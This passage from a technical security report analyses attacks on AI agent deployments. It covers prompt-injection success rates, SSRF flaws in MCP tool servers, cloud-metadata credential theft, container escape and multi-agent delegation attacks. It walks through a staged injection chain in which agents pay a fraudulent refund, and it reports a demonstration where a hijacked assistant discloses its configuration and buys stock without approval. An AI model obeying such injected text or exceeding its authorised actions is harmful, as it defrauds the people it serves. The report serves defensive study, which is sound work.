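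These crossings include transfers between tools and between locations on the same server, so the rates don't measure movement from an internal server to an exposed one. They do show that data can leave its proper place without any hostile text in the context, in which case a filter that looks for injections would find nothing to remove. An attacker can later use a credential that ends up in a poorly protected place. In the example deployment, if the agent copied the billing server's password from a staff document into an email to a partner, anyone who got into the partner's mailbox would have it.

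A general privacy reminder in the model's instructions had little effect, but detailed rules with examples of safe output cut GPT-5.4's rate of mistaken copying from 13.9% to 0.3% without reducing the number of tasks it completed. The same rules helped other models less. On one set of tasks, including those that required copying, they lowered the overall copying rate from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. None of these runs included an attacker. In an attack, the context would also contain text that contradicts the rules, so an operator cannot count on a rate of 0.3%.

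Li and colleagues also tested a guard outside the model that tracked the planted strings and blocked calls that would write them elsewhere. They ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the browser tasks, where leaks were most common. Over 39 pairs of runs, the share with a leak fell from 79.5% without the guard to 51.3% with it, and the model completed about as many tasks as before. The true rates may be higher, because the detector recognized only verbatim copies of a credential or of a long piece of one, and would miss encoded or paraphrased versions.

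### How far training helps

The attack in the example deployment fails if the model ignores the instruction on the web page, which developers train their models to do. For a while there was reason to fear that better models would be easier to attack. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports 2,000 attacks on nine agents, in which the more capable models were more vulnerable because they were better at calling tools and following instructions, including the attacker's.

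More recent results from Anthropic suggest that training can outweigh this effect. The company publishes success rates for injection attacks in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some of the tests come from Gray Swan, an outside security firm. The figures below come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, from news coverage in VentureBeat, and from a summary of the June 2026 card by Digital Applied (2026).

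| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% |
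| | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

Rates from different tests aren't comparable, but where two models faced the same test, the newer one did better. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described them as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for this kind of injection. (The two names refer to one model with different safeguards.)

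The improvement has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable regressions. Yet Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, improved on Opus 4.8 in the coding test. A model can evidently get better in one setting and worse in another. Results for Opus 4.6 varied even more by setting. No attacks succeeded in coding, but more than three in four did when the model worked through a graphical interface. An operator needs the figure for the setting most like the deployment, but there may not be one for an agent that combines a web reader, a mailbox and customer records.

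### Small rates and many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and 200 attempts give

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

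Cutting p to a tenth of a percent would still leave an 18% chance over 200 attempts.

The formula's predictions depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, and the measured rates don't fit that assumption well. From the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt on Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, compared with the 78.6% in the table.

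A likely explanation is that scenarios differ. Some may be vulnerable to almost any attack and others to none, so one failed attempt would make the next more likely to fail. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario in a hundred and never in the other 99. The average success rate is still 1%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario also have only a 1% chance of producing a success. An average rate of 1% per attempt is therefore compatible with a 1% to 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts on the same scenario, as long as the attacker doesn't learn from failures.

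The higher figure applies to an attacker who doesn't care which deployment they get into. Someone who tries once against each of 200 unrelated deployments meets a new scenario every time, so the attempts are close to independent and the chance of getting into at least one is about 87%. An attacker with a single target has a lower chance, unless they can see why an attempt failed and adjust the next one. In that case p rises over successive attempts, and the formula may underestimate the risk. In the example deployment, the attacker also loses almost nothing when the model ignores a hostile page, and the attempt may go unnoticed.

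No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but the usual 95% bound still allows a true success rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario. The bound also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the model will meet. Attackers don't choose at random, and they can test their pages against the same public model before publishing them.

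## Movement over the network from an exposed server

An attacker can move over the network by making the exposed server connect directly to the internal one. They can do this through server-side request forgery (SSRF) or by taking over the exposed server and running their own code in its container. With SSRF, the attacker can send only the kinds of request that the exposed server's code can produce, so whether they can call an internal tool server depends largely on that code.

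### How a fetch tool relays requests

Any tool that connects to an address supplied by its caller can have an SSRF flaw. An attack on the page reader would run as follows.

1. The page reader receives a call that contains an address. The model's output supplied it, but it may have come from a hostile page already in the context.
2. The page reader looks up the host name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns an IP address.
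3. It connects to that IP address from its own container, so the connection can go wherever the container's network allows.
4. The program at that address answers as it would answer any neighbour.
5. The page reader returns the answer to its caller as if it were a web page.

If the caller is the host, the answer goes into the model's context, and the attacker still has to get it out, for example through another call to the page reader. The order-status server accepts connections from the internet, so an outsider who found such a flaw there could send the request and receive the answer without involving a model.

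*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) lists three groups of targets: internal network services, loopback services and cloud metadata services. In the example deployment, the internal services are the five internal tool servers. In a real deployment, they would often also include databases, dashboards and administration pages.

Loopback services listen only on localhost, so only programs on the same machine can connect to them. Their developers often leave out a password for this reason, which leaves the services open to any request that an attacker can make the machine send to itself. Containers reduce this risk, because a page reader alone in its container could reach no other service on localhost. In Kubernetes, however, all the containers in a pod share one localhost, so the page reader could reach a helper program in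 the same pod.

Software that manages the containers may also run outside them. ToolHive, which runs tool servers in containers, contacts remote tool servers to find out how to log in to them. OffSeq's *GHSA-pr64-jmmf-jp54* describes an SSRF flaw in that step. The code for this step runs directly on the host machine, so the restrictions on the containers do not apply to its requests.

### Credentials from the metadata service

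A virtual machine rented from a cloud provider often needs permission to use the provider's other services, such as file storage. To save operators from storing a password on each machine, the provider runs a metadata service at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254, that only the machine itself can reach. A program on the machine can request temporary credentials from this service. These credentials grant the permissions of the machine's role, the set of permissions the operator has assigned to it.

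This is another case of ambient authority, because being on the machine is enough to obtain the credentials. If one container needs to read customer files in cloud storage and the operator grants that permission to the whole machine, the page reader's container may be able to get the same access. The attacker can then usually call the cloud provider's public interface from elsewhere until the credentials expire, and a firewall between the exposed and internal tiers does not block those calls.

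*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August 2026 that hackers were using a critical SSRF flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, to steal credentials and other secrets. MLflow is not a tool server, but the theft works the same way in any program that relays requests.

Cloud providers have made it harder to obtain a machine's credentials from their metadata services. In the older version of Amazon's service, one ordinary GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page, returns the credentials. The newer version requires a PUT request with a particular header to get a token, then a second request with that token in another header. Google's and Microsoft's services also require a special header. A page reader that sends only GET requests with fixed headers can therefore obtain credentials only from Amazon's older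 version, which some machines still have switched on. Amazon's newer version can also limit its replies to one network hop, which normally keeps them from reaching a container on a bridge network. Operators who want their containers to use the machine's role raise that limit.

### Why one check on the address is not enough

The obvious defence is to refuse private addresses before connecting. Many tool servers try this, but the published flaws show several ways to implement the check incorrectly.

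The simplest mistake is to check the host name only as text. A page-reading tool in mcp-searxng, a tool server for web search, compared the name with a list of forbidden names and addresses but never looked up its IP address, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026). Anyone who owns a domain can point it at a private IP address, and the name will still look harmless. A tool server for CKAN, software that many governments use to publish data, still had a similar gap after its developers tried to close it. According to the open-source vulnerability database OSV, their filter recognized the word "localhost" but not another name for the same address.

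Looking up the name first is better, but a redirect can bypass the check. Suppose the page reader looks up an attacker's domain, finds a public IP address and connects. The attacker's website then redirects it to an internal address. If the page reader follows redirects automatically, as most software for fetching pages can, and checks only the original address, it will request the internal one without checking it. VulDB's *dmitryglhf mcp-url-downloader 0.1.0 Server-Side Request Forgery* describes this flaw in a small download tool, which looked up the address the caller supplied and blocked private destinations, but then followed redirects without checking them.

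DNS answers can also change between lookups. If the server looks up a name once to check it and again to connect, somebody who controls the domain can return a public IP address the first time and a private one the second time. The check passes, but the server connects to the private address. This technique is known as DNS rebinding.

To close this gap, the server has to check the IP address it connects to. It can look up the name once, check the resulting address, connect to that same address, and repeat this for every redirect. Syed recommends checking at connection time and not following redirects by default. But a page reader that refused all redirects would fail on many ordinary websites, so it probably has to follow them and check each one.

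Developers who know about the problem can still make mistakes in the code meant to prevent it. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed a flaw in mcp-fetch-server, another page-fetching tool server, with a severity of 9.2 out of 10. (A CVE number identifies a publicly listed software flaw.) The flaw was in two functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`, so the tool evidently checked addresses, but not well enough. OffSeq knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

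A server that needs only a few destinations can avoid most of this by refusing all others. The page reader can't do that, because it has to read sites that nobody listed in advance. Limiting the connections its container can make would help even when its own check fails.

### The flaws that Mohiuddin reported

In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that SSRF in tool servers was a structural problem and predicted that, if so, teams that shared no code or owner would keep making the same mistake. By October he had reported such flaws to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five have fixed them, according to his account in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026).

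Google's case, a flaw in its MCP Toolbox for Databases, has the best public documentation. The Toolbox lets a model query databases and web services. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Google's description of the flaw. The caller supplied only the path of the address, but a crafted path could make the web service redirect the request or could change the destination directly. The Toolbox then followed it without checking the target's IP address. Google rates the flaw 8.0 and lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. It also names "a malicious data-driven prompt" as a possible source of the path, which suggests that Google thinks injected text could be enough to start the attack. The fix adds lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and protection against DNS rebinding. Google credits Mohiuddin for the report.

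According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's documentation-search server had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only domains on a list, but the other fetched any address the caller gave it. JPMorgan had adapted this component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the adaptation apparently introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin rates the flaw as medium severity and says that JPMorgan's disclosure team confirmed it and deployed a fix.

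Mohiuddin also says that Weaviate restricted the address settings of its Google module to Google's own servers. DINUM runs the official tool server for France's open-data platform. This server fetched addresses supplied with the data, and Mohiuddin is again the source for the claim that DINUM has fixed the flaw. The server's operators state in data.gouv.fr's *datagouv-mcp* that anyone may use the public copy without restriction. A public server needs a reliable check on addresses more than most, since it has no logins to keep attackers out.

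These cases fit the prediction well, especially JPMorgan's, where the original project lacked the flaw. The five fixed servers don't give a rate without the total number that Mohiuddin examined. He also says that five US federal tool servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

An SSRF flaw can also expose credentials without reaching anything internal. A second flaw in Google's Toolbox, which OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) rates at 8.4, was in a tool that fetched further pages of health records and accepted the next page's address from the caller without checking it. Depending on the configuration, the request could leak either the user's access token or the server account's token, which had broader permissions. An attacker who received the server's token could use its permissions without going through the server again.

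### The Grafana server

In most of these cases, the attacker can choose little about the request except its address. However, a flaw in the tool server for Grafana, a widely used program for monitoring computer systems, let the caller control nearly every part of the request.

An earlier flaw in the same place let attackers obtain the server's Grafana access token by putting their own address in a header called `X-Grafana-URL`. Callers could use this header to name a Grafana installation, and the server would connect to it with the token from its own settings. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026), published in July, calls this a confused-deputy flaw. The fix stopped the server from sending its token to other addresses, but callers could still choose the address.

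Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security reported the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-19516, in August. It let a caller choose the destination, method, path and body of a request and read the response, according to Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026). The destination could be an internal, loopback or metadata service. Grafana Labs rated the flaw 9.1 and fixed it in version 1.1.0.

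*Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) reports a test in which a harmless program on an internal network recorded whatever reached it. The program received the POST request and body that the caller had chosen, but not Grafana's token, so the July fix did protect the token. The caller then received the program's reply. In a second test, Fogel imitated the two steps of Amazon's newer metadata service. The caller sent the PUT request, received a token and used it to obtain test credentials. The extra step of requesting a token, which stops a tool that can only fetch pages, therefore didn't stop this server. Fogel tested no live Grafana installation or metadata service, and whether a real attack would get that far depends on where the server runs.

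The affected releases also required no credentials from callers. They checked only the format of the session identifier and accepted one that Fogel had made up. Grafana Labs added optional authentication in version 1.1.0, which it regarded as an improvement rather than a vulnerability fix. If an operator upgrades but doesn't turn authentication on, anyone on the network can still use the server, although callers can no longer choose where it sends requests.

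Authentication alone would not have fixed the SSRF flaw either. n8n-mcp, a tool server for the workflow program n8n, had a similar flaw that only logged-in users could exploit. According to Fluid Attacks' *Server-side request forgery (SSRF) In n8n-mcp*, any customer with valid credentials for a shared installation could reach the operator's metadata service.

To exploit the Grafana flaw, the attacker has to set the `X-Grafana-URL` header on the HTTP request. In an ordinary host, the client writes the headers, and the model's output supplies only the tool's name and arguments. Text on a web page would therefore probably not be enough, and the attacker would need a direct connection to the server, which a compromised container on the same network has.

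### Can a forged request call an internal tool server?

No one reported using SSRF to call a second tool server in any of these cases. The following requirements for such a call are derived from the rules of the protocol revision of 28 July 2026. They assume that the internal server follows those rules and requires no credentials.

Under the previous revision of the Model Context Protocol, a client began with a handshake. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client then had to include in a header of every later request. An attacker forging requests would often have needed to read that identifier from one reply and send it back in the next request. The release-candidate post from Model Context Protocol (2026) shows the same tool call reduced to a single request.

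That one request must still have the right form. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires a POST request with a structured message in its body that names the tool and gives its arguments. Three headers must state the protocol version, the type of operation and the tool's name, and the server must reject the request if any of them is missing or differs from the body. A tool's definition can require further headers that repeat some of its arguments. The specification also recommends that servers that support only this revision refuse GET requests.

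An ordinary page reader sends a GET request with no body and with headers that its developer chose, so it cannot call such a server, whatever address it receives. A redirect doesn't help, because no redirect turns a GET into a POST.

| What the attacker controls | What they can do to the internal tool server |
|---|---|
| The address of a GET request | Learn that something is there, but not call a tool |
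| The address and body of a POST request | Not call a tool, because the required headers are missing |
| The address, method, headers and body, without seeing the reply | Call a tool blindly, for example to change a record or send an email |
| All of these, and the reply reaches the attacker | List the tools, call them and read the results |

The second Google flaw belongs in the first row and the Grafana flaw in the last. In the first Google flaw, the operator's configuration determined the rest of the request, so a redirected request would have had a body and headers meant for a different service. They would be very unlikely to form a valid tool call.

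The attacker also needs to know the internal server's address, the tool's name and its arguments. An attacker who receives replies can ask the server for its list of tools. Without replies, they have to guess, which is easier if the operator has given the server an obvious name such as `records` and runs a popular open-source tool server whose tools anyone can look up.

Some page readers open pages in a real browser, and Syed cites public reports of SSRF in one such tool server, Microsoft's Playwright. Scripts on a web page can send POST requests with a body and extra headers, so the attacker would control more than the address. Browsers normally check that the receiving server allows such a request before sending it to another site, but DNS rebinding can avoid that check by making the internal server appear to belong to the attacker's domain. The browser still includes that domain in the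 Origin header, so this is the one case on a container network in which the mandatory Origin check blocks an attack.

The July revision helps attackers who control the whole request but can't see replies, because they no longer need a session identifier. It hinders attackers who can't set headers, because a server that follows the new rules rejects a POST request without special headers. Some older servers that assigned no session would have accepted such a request.

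Real servers may not follow the rules, however. The revision is only a few months old, and a server that still supports old clients may treat a request without a version header as coming from one of them. Fogel's invented session identifier shows that the handshake didn't always protect older servers either. Operators should not rely on the required headers for security. They are meant to let intermediate software route requests without reading the body, and anyone who controls a whole request can fill them in correctly.

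The result in every row depends on credentials. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that, with sessions gone, each request carries the caller's identity in its Authorization header. If the customer-records server requires a valid token in that header, a forged request without one fails. An attacker would first have to steal a token the internal server accepts or find an exposed server that attaches one.

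A GET request that calls no tool can still expose an internal web page, a staff document on an ordinary file server or, through Amazon's older metadata service, the machine's credentials.

### Running code inside the exposed server

Attackers who can run their own code in the page reader's container are free of these limits. They can send HTTP requests with any method and headers, and can use other protocols, such as database protocols.

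Command injection is a common way to break into a tool server. Some tool servers build a command line from the caller's text and pass it to the operating system's shell, which treats certain characters as separators between commands. If the server doesn't remove or neutralize these characters, part of the text meant as an argument runs as a separate command.

The community-maintained aws-mcp-server, which lets a model run Amazon's command-line tool, has more than once had a flaw that lets attackers run commands on its host system. In CVE-2025-5277, a crafted prompt that reached the model could cause arbitrary commands to run there. A later case, CVE-2026-5058, received a severity score of 9.8. The attacker doesn't need a connection to the tool server, because the model's output can contain the command and the client delivers it. Once the command has run, the attacker works over the network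 and no longer needs the model.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) can also lead to code execution. An abstract for the security conference TROOPERS describes two flaws in a widely used tool server for Atlassian's products, CVE-2026-27825 and CVE-2026-27826. Together they let an attacker without credentials start with a forged request, write files to the server and then run code. An operator who treats an SSRF flaw as a risk only to internal web pages may therefore underestimate it.

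### What the intruder inherits

A container keeps the intruder away from the rest of the machine's files and processes, but everything the server could use is now theirs.

An intruder who controls an exposed server can reach the same systems over the network as the server itself. In the example deployment, if the customer-records server requires no credentials, an intruder in the page reader can list its tools, call them and send the results to any address on the internet.

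The server must read its stored secrets to work, so encrypting them on disk doesn't help much against an attacker who can run code as the server. If each container holds only the secrets its own server needs, an attacker would get quite different secrets from each of the three exposed servers.

| Server taken over | Secrets it needs | What the intruder gains from them |
|---|---|---|
| Page reader | None | Nothing beyond its network position |
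| Support-mailbox reader | Access to the mailbox | All support mail, and any password-reset links sent there |
| Order-status server | Access to the order database | Every partner's orders, not only those of one partner |

Some operators load one settings file into every container for convenience. The page reader would then also hold the order database's password, which it never uses, and its row in the table would be as bad as the others.

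Requests that arrive after the takeover may contain more secrets. The intruder can read every call the host sends to the server, including its arguments and token. If the host presents the same token to all its tool servers, the intruder can take it from a call to the page reader and use it on the customer-records server. This fails if the token is valid only for the page reader.

The metadata service is also easier to use from inside, because an intruder can send the PUT request and headers that Amazon's newer version requires. The main remaining obstacle is the limit of one network hop. With the credentials from aws-mcp-server's machine, an intruder might read stored files, query databases or create a new user account to keep their access. Which of these will work depends on the role's permissions, which are likely to be broad for a tool server that manages cloud services.

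Unless the operator turns this off, Kubernetes puts a service-account token, a credential for the interface that controls the cluster, in a standard place in each container. Most tool servers never use it. The default account has few permissions, so its token alone is often little use to an intruder. But some operators give an account broader rights to make one program work, then let other pods share it. If that account can read the cluster's stored secrets, an intruder in the page reader can collect the internal servers' passwords without attacking those servers. An account that can create pods is more dangerous, because the intruder can start a pod that mounts those secrets or the files of the machine it runs on.

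The most dangerous thing to find in a container is usually Docker's control socket, the file through which programs send commands to Docker. Operators sometimes mount it in a container whose program has to start or inspect other containers. Anyone who can use the socket can tell Docker to start a new container with the machine's entire file system attached, which in most installations gives them administrator control of the machine. Mounting the socket as read-only doesn't prevent this, because the restriction applies to the file and not to the commands sent through it. A page reader doesn't need the socket, but a gateway that launches tool servers in containers may well need it or an equivalent, which makes the gateway a more valuable target than most of the servers behind it.

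Without the socket or some other excessive privilege, an intruder needs a flaw in the operating system or the container software to escape the container. Restarting the container from a clean image removes most changes made inside it, but does not cancel any passwords, tokens or cloud credentials the intruder has copied, so the operator has to replace those separately.

If every internal server refuses an intruder for lack of credentials, the intruder can still reach the model's context. The next time the host calls the page reader, the intruder can return a page containing a prompt injection.

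## Movement between agents and across protocols

An operator can divide work between agents so that the one that reads web pages has no access to customer records. The agents still have to pass each other tasks, and an attacker's text can travel inside those tasks.

### How one agent delegates to another

Each agent is a model with its own host, clients and tool servers. In delegation, agent A passes a task to agent B, which trusts A and has different tools. Agents can do this through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google created. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, writes that MCP connects an agent to a tool, while A2A lets one agent send a task to another and get the result back. Agents publish "cards" that describe them, and other agents read the cards and hand over work without a person in between.

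A tool call names one tool, which ordinary program code then runs. When agent A delegates a task to agent B, it usually sends a few sentences of plain language, and B's model decides which of B's tools to use. A does not need its own permission to use those tools.

### One instruction, three agents

Suppose the operator of the example deployment replaces its single agent with three:

- The reading agent uses the page reader and the support-mailbox reader, and may send tasks to the records agent.
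- The records agent uses the customer-records and staff-documents servers, and may send tasks to the billing agent.
- The billing agent uses the billing and outgoing-email servers, and can issue refunds.

The other two servers are not involved. The agents authenticate each other, and the reading agent has no credential for any internal server. An attacker who has altered a customer's website wants a refund paid into their own bank account.

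1. An employee asks the reading agent to check the customer's address on the website. The page also contains an instruction to have the customer's last payment refunded to a new account.
2. The reading agent's model follows the instruction and sends the records agent a task, to arrange a refund for a customer with new bank details. The records agent confirms that the task comes from the reading agent, which may send it tasks.
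3. The records agent looks up the customer, adds the correct invoice number and sends the task on. The billing agent confirms that it comes from the records agent.
4. The billing agent's model calls the billing server with valid credentials, and the server pays the refund.

| Agent | How the instruction arrives | Sender the agent can verify | What the instruction can now bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
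| Reading agent | As text on a web page | None | Reading pages and mail, sending tasks |
| Records agent | As a task | The reading agent | Looking up customers and staff documents |
| Billing agent | As a task with a correct invoice number | The records agent | Refunds and outgoing email |

The reading agent is allowed to send tasks to the records agent, which is allowed to send tasks to the billing agent, which is allowed to issue refunds. Nobody gave the reading agent permission to issue refunds, but no check tests for that permission because each check covers only one step.

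Dividing the work among agents also reduces the attacker's reach less than it seems to. With the earlier figures, the single agent's credentials opened 13,640 items. The reading agent's credentials open none of them, but the agents it can delegate to can open 5,000 customer records, 600 staff documents and 8,000 invoices, or 13,600 items in total. This is an upper limit, and the records agent could lower it by accepting only a few kinds of task from the reading agent.

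An agent is also more likely to obey the instruction when another agent passes it on. Developers train models to distrust instructions in tool results, but the records agent receives this one as its task, where a user's request would normally be. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes a similar effect inside a single agent, called "instruction privilege escalation". The software around the model relabels an attacker's text as a user or system instruction when it reassembles the context, and the model then obeys it. Delegation can relabel text in the same way during normal operation.

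Whether extra agents make the attack harder depends largely on this effect. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the chances that each agent acts on the instruction once it arrives, the attack succeeds with probability

q₁ × q₂ × q₃.

If all three probabilities were 1%, the attacker would succeed once in a million attempts, and dividing the work would be an excellent defence. But if only the reading agent's probability were 1%, and the other two agents carried out 95% of the tasks that other agents sent them, the attacker's chance of success would be 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9%, hardly better than with one agent. These numbers are invented, and a real records agent might well request an explanation when an address check leads to a refund.

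*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* summarizes work by Kim and colleagues showing that an outside agent can get an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations without breaking the protocol or escalating privileges.

The billing agent may not know which person the task is for. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put three specialist agents behind A2A. They found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. They would still choose A2A again. Passing on the employee's identity, for example in a delegated token, would stop the refund only if the employee had no right to issue one.

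An agent that receives a task can attack the agent that sent it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "agent session smuggling", which exploits protocols, such as A2A, that can maintain a conversation over several messages. The certification body PECB recounts a demonstration in which a malicious remote agent drew a financial assistant into extra exchanges that an ordinary chat window would not have shown to the user. The assistant disclosed its configuration, tool schemas and earlier conversations. In a second scenario, it bought stock without the user's approval. Both scenarios were staged, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it would succeed.

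### Lateral movement in the Promptware Kill Chain

Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages from first access to final goal. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to attacks that begin with a prompt injection. Its seven stages are initial access, privilege escalation (getting the model past its safety training), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and action on the objective. An attack can skip or combine stages.

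Lateral movement can be classified by the boundary it crosses. On a single device, a compromised agent can trigger another agent in the same application or use the application's permissions to start other programs. *Invitation Is All You Need* (August 2025) describes a calendar invitation that led Google Assistant to operate smart-home devices and spy on the user through Zoom.

The attack can also spread between users of the same application. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, arrived in an email and made the recipient's email assistant put copies of the hostile text into outgoing messages. Other people's assistants then read those messages, so one successful injection can compromise many systems.

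Hostile text moves between applications when one application stores or publishes it and another later reads it. In AgentFlayer (August 2025), a hostile Jira ticket reached the code editor Cursor, whose model leaked credentials.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026, and 11 of them reached the lateral-movement stage. None of the three cases from 2023 did, compared with three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 onward. They chose prominent cases and included researchers' demonstrations along with real incidents, so these figures don't measure the share of real attacks that spread, and part of the rise may reflect what researchers decided to try.

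The 11 cases also differ a good deal. The paper labels four as using permissions the application already had and three as worms or other self-replicating attacks. It labels only one, the Prompt Infection demonstration of October 2024, as movement from agent to agent. The definition also excludes some attacks that others would count as lateral movement. In an attack on Slack's AI assistant, for example, a message in a public channel led to the theft of data from a private one, but the paper records no lateral movement.

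### Protocol pivoting

Mohiuddin, who reported the SSRF flaws to Google and JPMorgan, publishes his papers as Anas Mohiuddin Syed. In May 2026 he gave the name "protocol pivoting" to an attack that enters through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to reach capabilities available only through another. Syed sets out four steps in his draft on MCP security:

1. An injected instruction enters content that an agent using MCP processes.
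2. The instruction causes the agent to call an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

For example, a supplier's web page might lead a company's agent to look up the highest price the company would pay. The agent might then ask a purchasing agent to make a deal at that price with the supplier's agent in the company's name.

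The evidence is thinner for the later steps. The attacks on GitHub and Jira users demonstrated the first two with a single agent. Kim and colleagues' work and the Prompt Infection demonstration make the third plausible, but Syed does not test the fourth.

It is also doubtful that the change of protocol matters much. The attack in the refund example would work just as well if all three agents used A2A or a private format. A boundary between protocols mainly adds a place where checks can fail to match. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this "cross-protocol confusion" and attributes it to differences in how the protocols handle trust, authentication and capabilities. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that no existing framework examines the security of the point where a system translates between two protocols. Both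 papers predate Syed's term.

The draft never had any formal standing in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. It was an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. Syed, its only author, submitted it as an individual, and it expired on 3 December 2026. He tested individual flaws, such as SSRF, in servers that he had built to contain them, and left validation on production systems to future work. The draft includes no field measurement of the full chain.

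### The October 2026 reports

In early October, news reports described agents passing malicious commands to each other over MCP and A2A. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through MCP trust relationships"), credits the research to Mohiuddin, who published it on 24 May in the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026).

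The preprint analyses three scenarios. In the first, an attacker who has influenced an agent through MCP gains further privileges over A2A because the next agent trusts the first. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to gain access to MCP capabilities. In the third, text that entered the context through one protocol changes what the agent does through another. Syed also analyses why existing defences fail, and proposes a formal model of trust boundaries and three mitigations that do not depend on the protocol. In the abstract, he describes the attacks as scenarios and gives no number of trials or success rate.

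The new findings in October concerned individual tool servers. Antipov cites the redirect flaw in Google's Toolbox and a minor flaw (severity 2.7) in a data-export server from the security company Rapid7. The Rapid7 flaw let an attacker insert data into a query. The five fixes Stanciuc reported were also for flaws in single servers. These flaws are good evidence for the second step of protocol pivoting, in which a tool contacts an internal service, but none involved one agent sending a command to another. The claim in Antipov's headline therefore goes well beyond the published evidence.

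*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* similarly criticizes earlier research on A2A for finding flaws in the protocol's trust model without showing how an attacker would build a complete attack from them. Antipov's practical advice is still sound. He recommends that developers treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and require separate authorization for sensitive actions.

### Compared with stolen passwords and software exploits

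In an ordinary intrusion, an attacker might take over a receptionist's computer, find an administrator's password on it and log in to the file server. The refund attack also begins at a weak point, exploits trust between components and uses valid credentials. In both cases, the permissions of each component limit how far the attacker gets.

One difference is that the attacker in the refund example never holds a credential or needs a network path to the later agents. Each agent uses its own credential. Changing every password, a standard response to an intrusion, wouldn't stop the attack, because the hostile text would still be on the website. If an agent had saved the text in a mailbox, a ticket or its long-term memory, the operator would have to find and remove those copies too.

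Injected text is a less dependable way to move between agents than a stolen password, which works until somebody changes or blocks it. A model may ignore an instruction it followed the day before, or drop the important part when it rewrites the task for the next agent. But rewriting also makes the attack harder to recognize. Brodt and colleagues discuss a detector for worms that looks for outgoing text resembling what came in. It can act only after the first infection, and its developers have to update it as attackers change their methods. The detector can match a worm like Morris II because the worm has to copy itself, but the billing agent receives a refund request that the records agent has reworded and that may not resemble the attacker's text.

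An intruder with a stolen password usually has to explore the network to find the next target. Injected text can get the model to reveal which files, tools and other agents are available, but this worked in only one of the 36 cases, a demonstration from August 2024. Many attackers already know the target application and write the steps in advance.

Most of these attackers also couldn't change the plan once the injected text was in place. They kept control through prompts alone in only two of the 36 cases, by making the assistant fetch new instructions repeatedly. In several others, the text got the agent to run code that installed conventional malware, which the attacker then used to keep control.

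## How many deployed tool servers are open to attack

An attacker who moves over the network needs a flawed or unprotected server to start from. Researchers have tried to count such servers by scanning the internet, searching public directories and analysing source code. Their figures differ widely, largely because each method finds a different set of servers.
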